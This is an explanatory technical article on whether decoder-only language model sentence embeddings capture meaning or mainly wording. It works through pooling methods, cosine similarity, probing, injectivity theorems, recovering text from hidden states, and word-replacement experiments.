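# Do decoder-only language model embeddings encode sentence meaning or mainly surface wording?

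## Sentence vectors, word overlap and what it means to encode meaning

A sentence embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole sentence. Search engines and clustering tools use these vectors because computers can compare them quickly. A search engine embeds its documents once, stores the vectors, and answers a query by finding the stored vectors closest to the query's vector. This works only to the extent that closeness between vectors reflects closeness in meaning.

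For years most sentence embeddings came from bidirectional encoders such as Google's BERT, in which every word of a sentence can draw on every other. GPT-style models are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). This training does not produce a sentence vector, so researchers have to assemble one from the model's internal states. They disagree about whether the resulting vectors reflect what sentences mean or mainly which words they contain.

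Three sentences make the question concrete:

- Anchor: "A red car hit the blue truck"
- Paraphrase: "The blue truck was struck by a red car"
- Distractor: "A blue car hit the red truck"

A reader of English groups the anchor with the paraphrase, while a program that counts shared words groups it with the lexical distractor. A lexical distractor shares most of its words with the anchor but means something different.

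The usual measure of shared wording is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two sentences have in common divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Ignoring capitals, the anchor has seven distinct words and the paraphrase has nine. They share six (*a, red, car, the, blue, truck*) out of ten distinct words in total, so their overlap is 6/10 = 0.6. The anchor and the distractor contain the same seven words, so their overlap is 7/7 = 1.0. The exact figures depend on how the text is prepared. Dropping function words such as *the* and *by* would raise the paraphrase's overlap with the anchor to 4/6, or about 0.67, and leave the distractor's at 1.0. Jaccard overlap ignores word order, which here accounts for the entire difference in meaning between the anchor and the distractor.

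### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

A decoder-only model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), this vocabulary has 50,257 entries in GPT-2 and more than 200,000 in some recent models. Short common words are usually one token each, so the anchor can be treated as seven tokens. The model looks up a learned vector for each token. This starting vector is the same wherever the token occurs, except that some models, including GPT-2, add a position signal to it.

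A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state, written here as $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for token $t$ and layer $\ell$. In the standard design, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, set out step by step, each layer adds two terms to what was already there:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + f_t^{(\ell)}$$

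The term $f$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only step that moves information from one token to another. For attention, the layer computes three vectors from each token's current state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value flows in:

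$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le t, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention term is the sum of the values $v_j$ weighted by $\alpha_{t,j}$, after one more learned transformation. (Real models run many such heads side by side and join their outputs.)

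The zero weight for $j > t$ makes the attention causal, meaning that no token can draw on a later one. This restriction is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once. If the state at *hit* could draw on the word after it, the model could copy that word instead of predicting it. Bidirectional encoders do not mask later tokens in this way.

Causal attention limits sentence vectors because a token's state cannot hold information from later tokens, as Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. The anchor and "A red car hit the brakes" share their first five tokens, so the hidden states of those tokens are identical at every layer, although one sentence describes a collision and the other may describe avoiding one. In the anchor, the state at *car* can encode that the car is red, but the state at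 *hit* cannot encode what the car hit. Only the state at *truck* can draw on the full sentence.

The model produces a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer. LLaMA-2 7B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. Counting the starting vectors, it produces 7 × 33 = 231 vectors for the seven-token anchor, but a sentence embedding must be a single vector.

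### Readouts

A readout is any rule for getting from the grid to a single vector: which layer, which tokens, what weighting, and whether to wrap the sentence in a prompt first. Four simple ones recur throughout the literature. For a sentence of $T$ tokens, with the layer fixed, they are:

$$\text{mean pooling:} \quad e = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

$$\text{position-weighted mean:} \quad e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + T}\, h_t$$

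$$\text{last-token pooling:} \quad e = h_T$$

$$\text{EOS pooling:} \quad e = h_{T+1}, \text{ where token } T+1 \text{ marks the end of the sequence}$$

Mean pooling is the natural first choice, but under causal attention early tokens feed into every later state, so a plain average leans toward the words that open the sentence, as *MEXA* (2024) points out. To correct this, Muennighoff (2022) proposed a position-weighted mean in *SGPT*, which gives later tokens more weight. In the anchor sentence, *truck* gets a weight of 7/28 and the opening *A* gets 1/28. Last-token pooling keeps only the final state, the only one that has the entire sentence behind it. EOS pooling, which *Causal2Vec* (2025) describes as the typical form of last-token pooling, takes that state from an added end-of-sequence marker instead of from whichever word comes last. In both cases, the embedding depends on a single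 position, and the tokens nearest the end may have an outsized influence on it.

Two papers use the word "centroid" for different averages. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) use it for the result of mean pooling, which averages over the tokens of one sentence. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) use it for an average over many sentences. Their semantic centroid for the anchor would be the mean of the vectors for its translations into languages such as Spanish, Turkish and Arabic. This averaging is meant to keep the shared meaning and cancel out the particular wordings. They also build syntactic centroids from sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. The anchor's group would include "A small dog chased the old cat" and also the distractor. Averaging over tokens blurs word order within a sentence,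 while averaging over sentences blurs whatever the sentences do not share, so a finding about one kind of centroid is weak evidence about the other. From here on, "mean pooling" refers to the average over tokens, and "semantic centroid" to the average over sentences with the same meaning.

### Cosine similarity, and what averaging alone can do

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, nearly everyone uses the cosine of the angle between them:

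$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1. Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length one gives the same ranking, since its square equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. Cosine is a conventional measure, but it is not guaranteed to track meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, warn against using it blindly, because for some linear models the training objective does not determine the cosines.

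Suppose now that the model had no layers at all, only the fixed starting vector for each word. Mean pooling would give the anchor

$$\frac{1}{7}(v_{a} + v_{red} + v_{car} + v_{hit} + v_{the} + v_{blue} + v_{truck})$$

and would give the distractor the same seven terms in another order. The two embeddings are identical and their cosine is exactly 1. Adding GPT-2's position signals changes nothing, because both sentences fill positions one to seven and the signals add up to the same total. Better word vectors would not help either. Even if *hit* and *struck* had the same vector, the paraphrase could at best tie with the distractor, since no cosine exceeds 1.

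The other readouts do no better on fixed word vectors. The table gives the cosines for the simplest case, which ignores capitalization and position signals and puts each word's vector at right angles to all the others.

| Readout on fixed word vectors | Anchor and paraphrase | Anchor and distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Last-token pooling | 0.00 | 1.00 |
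| EOS pooling | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The position-weighted mean distinguishes the anchor from the distractor because *red* and *blue* have swapped positions and therefore weights. But it gives the paraphrase a much lower similarity to the anchor, because the whole sentence is reordered. Last-token pooling compares *truck* with *truck* for the distractor and *truck* with *car* for the paraphrase. The end marker is the same in all three sentences.

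So if a real model's embeddings put the paraphrase closer, the model's layers must be responsible. After a layer of attention, the state at *blue* in "A blue car" can differ from the state at *blue* in "A red car hit the blue truck", so the two sentences' averages can differ too. Experiments are needed to show whether they differ enough, and in the right direction, to put the paraphrase closer.

### Three senses of "encode"

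Papers on this subject say that a vector "encodes" meaning, and they use the word for at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, a vector encodes a sentence's meaning if no other sentence gets the same vector, because someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence and everything it conveys. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for standard decoder-only models. With probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different final-layer states at the last token, and ordinary gradient training does not undo this. The anchor and the distractor therefore differ, however slightly. But in this sense the vector encodes the exact wording just as fully as the meaning, so the theorem can't settle which of the two embeddings mainly encode. The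 theorem also concerns the last token's state rather than an average, and the fixed-vector example shows that averaging can give the same vector to sentences that were distinct before it.

In a more demanding sense, a vector encodes a property only if a simple probe can read the property off it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. For the car and the truck, one could collect many sentence vectors, label each by whether the car or the truck is red, and fit a linear rule that answers "car" if $w \cdot e + b$ is positive. If the rule also works on sentences outside the training set, the vectors contain this information in an accessible form.

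Researchers disagree about how simple the probe must be. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available to measure how much information a representation holds. They also conclude that, under a mild assumption, contextual representations hold as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so the question worth asking is how easily that information can be extracted. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes a similar point with encrypted messages, which contain the enemy's plans in full but are useless to anyone who cannot break the code. Without a limit on the probe, this sense of encoding becomes the same as the weaker one.

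Search by nearest vector depends on the third sense, in which meaning must determine the plain cosine similarity between pooled vectors, without a trained classifier. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as succeeding on a triplet only if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

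A vector can pass the probe test and fail this one. Take three invented embeddings in which the first two numbers reflect wording and the third records who is red, positive for the car and negative for the truck:

- Anchor: (1, 0, 0.1)
- Paraphrase: (0.8, 0.6, 0.1)
- Distractor: (1, 0, −0.1)

A probe that checks the sign of the third number is right every time. But the cosine is 0.80 between anchor and paraphrase and 0.98 between anchor and distractor, because the third number, which encodes meaning, is too small to affect the cosine much. It would have to grow from 0.1 to about 0.32 before the paraphrase scored higher than the distractor. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in neural networks generally, where a network can compute a feature reliably even though that feature accounts for little of the variation in its internal states. Similarity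 measures then largely fail to reflect the feature.

This is why studies that seem to contradict each other are often compatible. One study can train a probe and find that the vectors encode meaning, while another compares the raw cosines of the same vectors and finds that they mainly reflect wording. A poor cosine result may also come from how the sentence vector was extracted. The hidden state at *truck* may encode who hit whom, but averaging over seven tokens may obscure that information.

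Which model produced the vectors also matters. A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, but not to compare texts for similarity. Embedding models have usually gone through contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) also removes the causal mask when converting decoders into text encoders. Good cosine scores from a converted model therefore do not show that next-token prediction alone would produce them.

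## What next-token training gives reason to expect

A pretrained decoder has learned only to predict the next token, which supports two opposite expectations about its hidden states. One is that the state at the end of a sentence mostly reflects which word should come next, and any summary of the sentence is a by-product. The other is that a model cannot predict a whole passage well without representing its meaning, so training must push meaning into the states. Both arguments have some merit, partly because they concern different hidden states.

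### The final state and the next token

To make a prediction, the model compares the last-layer state $h$ at the current token with a learned output vector $o_x$ for every token $x$ in its vocabulary $V$:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot o_x)}{\sum_{y \in V} \exp(h \cdot o_y)}$$

Training lowers $-\log p(x)$ for the token that actually came next. Zhang and colleagues show that this loss has exactly the form of InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss. InfoNCE takes a query vector, one matching vector and a set of non-matching ones, and rewards a high similarity with the match relative to the rest. When developers train an embedding model this way, the query is a text and the match is another text that belongs with it. In next-token training, the query is $h$, the match is the output vector of the next token, and the rest of the vocabulary supplies the non-matches. Differentiating the loss gives the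 direction in which a training step pushes the state:

$$o_x - \sum_{y \in V} p(y)\, o_y$$

Each training step moves the hidden state $h$ toward the vector of the token that came next and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model predicted. The step does not compare the sentence with other sentences.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two sentences. One is about a merger and ends "the CEO said the deal was done". The other is about a patient and ends "the surgeon said the procedure was done". After *was*, both sentences could continue with much the same words, such as *done*, *complete* or *successful*. Training favors states at *was* that give these words high probability, so the two states may end up close together although the sentences have little else in common.

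Nikolaou and colleagues tested an extreme version of the possibility this pair illustrates. They added the ending "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The predicted next token was always *dog*. If the next token fully determined the last state, all 10,000 states would be identical, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two closest were 6.2 apart at the last layer. This rules out a complete collapse, but it doesn't show whether the shared ending pulled the states closer together. Testing that would require comparing them with the states for the same passages without the ending.

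Zhang and colleagues also measured how far ahead the last state is informative. They used the model's output vectors to rank candidates for the tokens that followed passages of 50 to 150 tokens. For the immediate next token, the last state reached a mean reciprocal rank above 0.7, where 1 would mean that the right token always came first. Its score dropped sharply for later tokens, while the scores for averages of attention value vectors dropped less. Ranking with output vectors detects only information that the state encodes as a next-token prediction, so the state could still hold information about later text in another form.

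The architecture gives a second reason for doubt about the last layer. A later token can draw on an earlier one only through keys and values, which each layer computes from the previous layer's states. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, so nothing computes keys or values from the outputs of layer 32. In the anchor sentence, "A red car hit the blue truck", the last-layer state at *car* affects only the prediction of the next token, while the state one layer down also feeds the states at every later token. During training, the last-layer state therefore receives signal only from that one prediction, while lower states also receive signal from errors at later positions.

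Mean pooling over the last layer therefore averages seven vectors. Training has shaped the first to predict what follows *A*, the second to predict what follows *A red*, and so on. This gives reason to doubt that the last layer is a good place to look for sentence meaning, but it doesn't prove that meaning is missing there. Each layer adds to the previous layer's vector instead of replacing it, so earlier information may survive to the end.

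### The end-of-sequence marker

The same argument from the training objective suggests that EOS pooling should work badly in a model without further tuning, but it is not experimental evidence.

Developers commonly join unrelated documents into long training sequences, with an end-of-sequence marker between them. The state at the marker then has to predict the first token of the next document. Because the documents are unrelated, the best prediction after any text is the overall frequency distribution of first tokens, which requires no information about the preceding text. If the sequence stops at the marker, or if developers leave that prediction out of the loss, the last-layer state there receives no training signal.

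More text on the same subject usually follows a full stop, so a model would predict that text less well if its state at the full stop held no information about the sentence.

The argument suggests that the summary at the marker will be weak, but some content should still reach it. The model applies the same weights at every position, so attention heads that gather content elsewhere will also bring some of it to the marker. The argument no longer applies once contrastive training uses the marker's state as the embedding, because the loss then directly rewards a useful summary there.

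### Meaning as a distribution over continuations

Next-token training gives some reason to expect embeddings to encode meaning, because a sentence's meaning affects what text is likely to follow it. After the anchor, a story might continue with "There was red paint on the truck's door." That continuation is about as likely after the paraphrase, "The blue truck was struck by a red car", and much less likely after the distractor, "A blue car hit the red truck". A model that gave it the same probability in all three cases would have a higher training loss than one that kept track of who hit whom.

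Zhang and colleagues connect this to truth-conditional semantics. On this view, which they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions under which it is true. Since no one can list every situation in which a sentence is true, they use its continuations as a stand-in, assuming that the probability of a continuation tracks the likelihood of the corresponding truth condition. This assumption is strong because a French translation of the anchor is true in exactly the same situations, but the text after it would mostly be in French.

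Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned the idea into a similarity measure. For them, the meaning of a sentence $A$ to a model is the function that gives every possible continuation $t = a_1 \dots a_m$ a score:

$$M_A(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid A, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})^{1/m}$$

The exponent $1/m$ turns the product into an average per token, so that long continuations do not score lower merely because they are long. The distance between two sentences is the average gap between their log scores, over $n$ continuations sampled from each:

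$$d(A,B) \approx \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{t} \left| \log M_A(t) - \log M_B(t) \right|$$

In the main experiments, for each pair of sentences, the model writes 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens after each sentence, then scores all 40 after both. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens gave most of the benefit. To use invented numbers, suppose the line about red paint had a log score of −2.0 after the anchor, −2.1 after the paraphrase and −2.9 after the distractor. It would add 0.1 to the sum for anchor and paraphrase, and 0.9 to the sum for anchor and distractor.

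They tested the measure on semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks, which contain sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The table gives the measure's rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets.

| Similarity from | GPT-2 | Falcon-7B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities after the sentence | 24.1 | 22.4 | 19.9 |
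| Next-token probabilities averaged over the sentence | 26.2 | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| Likelihood of one sentence after the other | 41.5 | 47.5 | 37.6 |
| Sampled continuations | 49.3 | 65.7 | 66.6 |

Continuations did far better than next-token probabilities, and the gap was wider in the two larger models. SimCSE, a BERT-based model with contrastive training, still scored higher, at 76.3. The first two rows, which Liu and colleagues call "last token" and "mean token", compare probability distributions over the vocabulary, not hidden states combined by the last-token pooling and mean pooling described earlier. Such a distribution reveals little about a sentence's meaning because common words such as *The* are often the likeliest continuation whatever the sentence means. The results in these two rows are consistent with the next-token argument, but they don't show how well pooled hidden states would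 do.

A good correlation on STS could also come largely from topic, since continuations of the distractor would mention cars, trucks and crashes too. A second experiment tests the direction of entailment, which can't be determined from topic alone. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues reason that if $A$ entails $B$, most continuations that fit $B$ will also fit $A$. They take the lower of the two scores for each continuation, $\min(M_A, M_B)$, as the overlap between the two meanings. If this overlap is closer to $M_B$ than to $M_A$, they predict that $A$ entails $B$.

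On pairs from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with entailment labels, LLaMA-13B got the direction of entailment right 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the continuations contain some information about logical relations, but that information is far from reliable. A more specific sentence is often longer, as in the example, so length may account for part of the result.

Liu and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, because those intentions lie outside the text. Liu and colleagues instead define meaning in terms of the model itself, then check how well that definition agrees with human judgment. For sentence embeddings, that agreement is what matters in practice.

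Even complete success in these tests would not show that a single vector encodes meaning, because a model continuing a sentence draws on the keys and values of every token at every layer. One variant in the paper is closer to an ordinary sentence embedding. It scores the same list of continuations for every sentence, so each sentence's scores form a vector. With 40 such continuations, Falcon-7B's correlation on one STS validation set fell from 74.7 to 53.3. Liu and colleagues chose the list at random, and a better list might reduce the drop.

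Zhang and colleagues tested pooled hidden states more directly by cutting long documents in two, mean-pooling each part, and checking whether each first part's vector was closest to that of its own second part. Scores were highest in the earliest layers, where hidden states are closest to the fixed word vectors, then fell quickly and only partly recovered. This suggests that shared words contributed a good deal to the correct matches, although the experiment did not control for them.

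### Different texts get different states

Whichever tendency is stronger, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues still guarantees, with probability one, that no two texts share a last-token state. The anchor and the distractor show how the proof works. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final state for text $s$, and take the squared distance between the two sentences' states:

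$$g(\theta) = \| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \|^2$$

The model combines operations such as sums, products and exponentials, so $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or, with probability one, nonzero at randomly drawn weights. A single setting of the weights at which the two states differ rules out the first case. The sentences first differ at the second word, *red* or *blue*, so the final states differ if one attention head copies that word to the last position. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length leave only finitely many pairs of texts, so the conclusion holds for all of them at once.

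After any finite number of training steps, the chance of landing on weights that give two different texts the same state is still zero. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none.

The theorem assumes initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, real-analytic components such as the GELU activation function, and gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. Its conclusion can fail if someone sets the weights by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had earlier proved a related result, but only for random initial weights. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the later theorem to each layer and notes that the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. Developers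 often use both, so tests on real models matter.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, but still found no match. Von Strauss also found no matches in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but did find a few at 4 bits.

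Since the exact wording can always be recovered from a state in principle, recovering it is little evidence of whether similarity between states follows wording or meaning. The anchor and its paraphrase must have different states, so no last-token state can represent meaning alone. But the difference may be tiny. Two vectors of length 100 that differ by 0.001 are distinct, as the theorem requires, yet their cosine is 1 to many decimal places.

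In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) sketch an extension of the theorem to next-token probabilities. Under its conditions, no two sentences have exactly the same distribution over continuations, so two sentences can be close in meaning, in the sense of Liu and colleagues, but never identical.

### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a text from its hidden states at one layer. Because attention is causal, SipIt can work from left to right. For the anchor, it tries candidate first tokens until one reproduces the first state, which identifies *A*. It then tries candidates after *A* until one reproduces the second state, which identifies *red*, and continues this way through the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, seven positions take at most about 352,000 trials. In practice, SipIt uses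 gradients to guide its search toward likely candidates. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with more than an hour for unguided search.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also recover tokens in order, but they adjust a continuous vector until it reproduces the target state and only then look for a matching token. On 10-token web texts and GPT-2 Small, their standard setting recovered 66.9% of texts exactly. A longer search that tested more candidate tokens recovered 97.5%. Most failures involved frequent function words, whose starting vectors lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. SipIt was faster and recovered every text in their comparison.

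Both methods need the states at every position, whereas a sentence embedding is one vector. Recovering the input from the last state alone is much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze several pretrained models and trained a second network to reconstruct the input from the last token's final-layer state. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the second network correctly reconstructed 34.8% of tokens in 16-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts.

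A small transformer that Badger trained specifically to reproduce its input allowed 95.4% recovery at 256 tokens, compared with 6.0% for the Llama model, so a lack of room in the vector does not explain the Llama model's low score. His explanation, which is close to the next-token argument, is that predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the last state store them all. The low scores do not contradict the theorem, because Badger limited the decoder's training to roughly 24 hours on an H100 chip. They show how much a decoder trained with moderate compute could extract, which is more relevant to anyone using the vectors.

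### Averages of hidden states

The theorem does not cover mean pooling. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it from the last token's state to the full set of states at a layer, but different sets of vectors can have the same average. With fixed word vectors, the anchor and the distractor have the same average at every setting of the weights, which is the "zero everywhere" case that the proof has to exclude.

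The available test is on DNA rather than text. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports finding no identical mean-pooled embeddings among sampled DNA sequences of length 100, though a finite sample cannot establish that none exist.

For the car and the truck, a short calculation shows that even crude attention breaks the tie. Take one layer without normalization, and let every token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The word at position $j$ then reaches every position from $j$ to 7, and its total weight in the attention terms is

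$$c_j = \sum_{t=j}^{7} \frac{1}{t}$$

This is 1.59 for the second word and 0.31 for the sixth. The distractor swaps *red* and *blue* between these positions, so its average differs from the anchor's whenever the two words have different value vectors. By the theorem's reasoning, one such setting is enough to make ties exceptional for this pair. A general proof for mean pooling would need a suitable setting for every pair of texts.

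Even with the tie broken, the distractor is closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is. If the word vectors are at right angles and the layer simply adds each attention average to the word's own vector, the cosine with the anchor is 0.95 for the distractor and 0.61 for the paraphrase.

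## Tests that replace single words

The calculation for the car and the truck used invented word vectors and a single crude layer, so it cannot show what a trained model does. A simple experiment on a trained model is to replace one word of a text, once with a synonym and once with an unrelated word. If the embedding encodes meaning, the synonym should change it less. Both edited texts keep all but one of the original words, so word overlap alone cannot explain a difference between their embeddings.

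### Synonyms against random words

Qureshi and colleagues replaced one, two or three words in each of 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, a nonfiction book about computer crime. The excerpts averaged 45.6 words and ranged from 13 to 122. The replacements were either synonyms or randomly chosen words, and they kept the number of tokens the same. In one excerpt, the police "treasure good relations with the business community". Replacing "good" with a synonym gave "right relations", and replacing it with a random word gave "than relations".

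They scored each edited text against its original with the cosine under mean pooling, the cosine under EOS pooling, and a new measure, the distance-to-distance ratio. The ratio uses $d(u,v) = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u,v)}$, the Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length one. Let $x_i$ be the starting vector of token $i$ and $y_i$ its vector after the model's layers, with primes for the edited text:

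$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\max_i d(x_i, x'_i)}{\max_i d(y_i, y'_i)}$$

The ratio divides the largest change in any token's starting vector by the largest change in any token's output vector. A high ratio means that the layers shrank the change. Qureshi and colleagues expected synonyms to give higher ratios because they hypothesized that a model shrinks the effect of edits that leave the text coherent.

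They then compared the 500 synonym scores with the 500 random-word scores in two ways. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the scores in one set to turn it into the other. The correlation $r$ compares the two scores across excerpts, and they took a low $r$ as a sign of good discrimination. With one word replaced, the results were:

| Score | Correlation $r$ | Earth mover's distance |
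|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.94 | 0.00006 |
| EOS pooling | 0.50 | 0.000003 |
| Distance-to-distance ratio | 0.47 | 0.62 |

When two words were replaced, the correlation rose to 0.92 for EOS pooling and 0.65 for the ratio. With three words replaced, it rose to 0.93 and 0.67. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that mean pooling is almost insensitive to small changes of meaning and that the ratio discriminates much better. But averaging should produce a tiny gap under mean pooling even if every token vector responds strongly to meaning.

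### How far one word can move an average

Let $\mu$ be the average of $n$ token vectors, and suppose an edit changes one of them by $\Delta$. The new average is $\mu + \Delta/n$. Only the part of $\Delta$ at right angles to $\mu$, written $\Delta_\perp$, turns the average toward a new direction. For a small change, the angle in radians is

$$\theta \approx \frac{|\Delta_\perp|}{n\,|\mu|}$$

and since $1 - \cos\theta \approx \theta^2/2$ for small angles,

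$$1 - \cos(\mu, \mu') \approx \frac{|\Delta_\perp|^2}{2n^2|\mu|^2}$$

The decrease in cosine is inversely proportional to the square of the text's length. For $n = 46$, close to the average excerpt length if each word is one token, a large edit with $|\Delta_\perp| = |\mu|$ lowers the cosine by only 1/4,232, or about 0.00024. The gap between synonyms and random words must usually be smaller still, because it is the difference between two such decreases. If random words gave $|\Delta_\perp| = |\mu|$ and synonyms gave $0.86|\mu|$, the gap would be 0.00006, which is what Qureshi and colleagues measured.

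This calculation leaves out the later tokens, whose states also change because they can attend to the edited word. When they are included, $\Delta$ is the sum of the changes at all tokens. Suppose 23 tokens follow the edit and each changes by a tenth as much as the edited one. If all the changes point the same way, the sum is 3.3 times as long and the cosine falls by about 0.0026. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the cosine falls by about 0.00029. Dilution therefore makes small gaps unsurprising, but it does not limit how large the gaps can be.

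Dilution also doesn't change which of the two edits scores higher. Both versions of an excerpt have the same $n$ and $\mu$, so the synonym version scores higher whenever its total $|\Delta_\perp|$ is smaller, however small the difference. Dilution does distort the comparison when one candidate changes a single word and the other rewrites the whole sentence. For example, adding "not" reverses the meaning with one extra token, while a paraphrase can change every token vector.

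### What the correlation and the ratio measure

Scores can correlate highly across excerpts even when the embedding perfectly distinguishes synonyms from random words. If every synonym version scored 0.0001 above its random counterpart, $r$ would be 1 and the synonym version would rank higher in all 500 pairs. Conversely, two sets of scores drawn independently from the same distribution would have a correlation near zero and no separation.

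Text length alone could produce much of the 0.94 correlation. The shortest excerpt has 13 words and the longest has 122, so by the dilution formula the same edit lowers the cosine about 88 times as much in the shortest excerpt as in the longest. The two versions of an excerpt therefore both score low if it is short and high if it is long. The rise in the EOS correlation from 0.50 to 0.92 is harder to explain, though a few extreme excerpts can change a correlation that much.

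The earth mover's distances are on different scales. Cosines in this experiment lie just below 1, while the ratio has no upper limit, and multiplying any score by 10,000 multiplies its earth mover's distance by 10,000. Qureshi and colleagues warn against comparing these distances across methods, but count the ratio's "much higher" distance in its favor. A fair comparison would use the share of excerpts in which the synonym version scores higher, but they plot the pairs of scores without reporting it.

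The ratio still gives some evidence about the token vectors, since its distributions for synonyms and random words were clearly separated. Taking a maximum over tokens avoids dilution, so the result suggests that individual token vectors carry a difference that averaging shrinks. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model's layers, because the numerator uses only the starting vectors and Qureshi and colleagues give no results for the denominator alone. The separation also fell from 0.62 to 0.34 and then 0.28 as they replaced more words, although three random words should damage a text more than one.

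The ratio cannot replace a sentence embedding because it compares two texts token by token and requires them to have the same length. It could not, for example, compare the seven-word anchor about the car and the truck with its nine-word paraphrase.

The random edits also often break the grammar. "Than relations" is not English, so a model could separate it from "right relations" by detecting the error, without representing what either phrase means. "Right relations" is also not a good synonym for "good relations". Replacing *good* with *poor* would be a better test, because it would change the meaning while keeping the sentence grammatical. Qureshi and colleagues describe their embeddings only as GPT-style and do not name the model, which matters because models differ widely in how tightly their vectors cluster.

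### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

The dilution formula has $|\mu|^2$ in the denominator, so a long average vector shrinks every difference. Averages are long when token vectors share a common direction, which is called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. In that layer, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would be low, because unrelated words would score higher on average.

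A simple model connects this figure to the one-word test. Suppose that every token vector is a shared vector plus an unrelated deviation, and that two random tokens have a cosine of $c$. Swapping one token for an unrelated one then lowers the cosine of the averages by about

$$\frac{1-c}{c\,n^2}$$

For 46 tokens, the fall is 0.0003 if $c$ is 0.6 and 0.000005 if $c$ is 0.99. The same edit looks about 65 times smaller in a strongly anisotropic layer.

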